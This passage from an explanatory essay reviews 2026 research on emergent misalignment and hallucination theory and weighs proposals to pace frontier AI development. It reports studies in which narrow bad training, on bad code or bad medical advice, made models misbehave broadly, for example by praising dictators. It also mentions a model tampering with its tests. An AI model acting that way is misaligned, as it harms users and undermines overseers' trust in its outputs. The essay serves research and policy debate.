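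Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that bad training data changes a model's character. They used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how far each of 822 questions lay from the bad data. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same bad material in a different format roughly halved the effect. They also identified the internal direction associated with misbehaviour in a model trained on bad code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse.

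This is the closest the debate comes to a forecast, because a developer could make it before the bad training begins. It also fits the fishing-trip result, since misbehaviour appears where a question resembles the training data. But it is still closer to a measured rule than to a theory. The correlation holds for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, and another AI model scored the answers. The rule also doesn't explain why training on bad code affects distant questions at all.

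*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes another proposal, that training produces general badness because it is an easier solution than badness confined to one subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the persona features to stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably corrupt a model, but training on made-up questions and answers based on the same material did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the quick recovery it first observed after a few good examples was mostly an artifact of their length.

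### The state of theory in 2026

No theory of deep learning can yet predict from a model's training which failures it will have. The most useful general rules are scaling laws, which researchers have measured since about 2020. They describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers add data and computing power. Developers can use them to plan a bigger model, but not to predict whether it will tamper with its tests.

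The account of hallucinations is the stronger of the two explanations. Its assumptions are explicit, and it applies to any model that learns to predict text, whatever the design, so it should still apply after the models of 2025 are replaced. Other mathematical work is further from practice. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an idealised learner that sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. They prove that for some collections of languages, the learner can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors, though more and more rarely. A developer cannot calculate a real chatbot's error rate from this result.

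Researchers have made more progress in using a model's internal activity to diagnose known faults than to find or remove unknown ones. Wang and colleagues say their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, it was simple to detect, and only a short period of training separated the two models. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the harmful pattern from a finished model, and all three failed. In the most informative attempt, the misbehaviour returned at the same dose as before, and about 97 per cent of the pattern was back in the part he had cleared.

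AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might shorten the wait for better theory. It should help most where someone has already stated the problem exactly. But in the two cases here, proofs were a small part of the difficulty. The hallucination theorem has a short proof that uses well-known ideas, including a method of Alan Turing's published in 1953. It took time to see that these ideas applied to hallucination. Bryan already had his equations, but missing measurements held him back. Emergent misalignment calls for large numbers of experiments, which AI agents can run much faster than people can.

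A computer can check every step of a proof, but judging whether an answer is misaligned is less certain. Scores from Li and colleagues' AI judge had a correlation of only 0.6 with human scores. The companies can also use the same AI to build stronger models sooner, so faster explanations may not reduce the number of unexplained failures in use.

### Proposals to gain time

On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training,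 and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait is short compared with the time explanations have taken. In the table, the time for the stall starts at Lilienthal's crash, although other fliers had surely stalled before then.

| Problem | Evidence available | Explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and drag of a real wing | 1889 | 1918 | 29 years |
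| Why wings stall | 1896 | 1904 | 8 years |
| Hallucinations | By 2020 | September 2025 | About 5 years |
| Emergent misalignment | Early 2025 | June 2025, still in dispute | About 4 months to the first account |

Even the fastest explanation would have missed a 90-day deadline, and the discovery that the repairs had hidden the problem came ten months after that. Amodei's 90-day wait is therefore unlikely to produce a theory of a new failure, but it could produce measurements. The Wrights did most of their wind-tunnel work between October and December 1901 and used the resulting tables for years. Ninety days is also long enough for outside evaluators to run long tasks and for a company to repair simple faults.

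A fixed wait between model generations would become more valuable if AI speeds up research. Suppose that a much stronger model arrives every six months and that a failure takes two years to explain. Four generations will arrive before the explanation. If AI makes both kinds of work four times as fast, the explanation takes six months and a new generation arrives every six weeks or so, so about four still arrive first. If a 75-day wait lengthens each gap between generations by the full 75 days, the number falls to about three at the slower pace, but to one or two at the faster one.

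David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford assessments and inspectors more easily than small ones. But the charge is less convincing against the wait itself, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models. A bigger worry should be competitors who don't wait, since a law in one country could not bind companies elsewhere.

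Another objection is that holding models back could delay the explanations. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, in a model that OpenAI had already released and let customers retrain. After learning to write bad code, the model praised dictators. Nadaf and Li and colleagues worked on models that anyone could download. If companies had kept all these models to themselves, the explanations would probably have come later, because outsiders could not have studied them. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection because it would put evaluators inside the companies and would not stop all releases. But a few dozen evaluators with 90 days are a poor substitute for thousands of curious outsiders, who may find failures that nobody asked them to look for, as Betley's team did.
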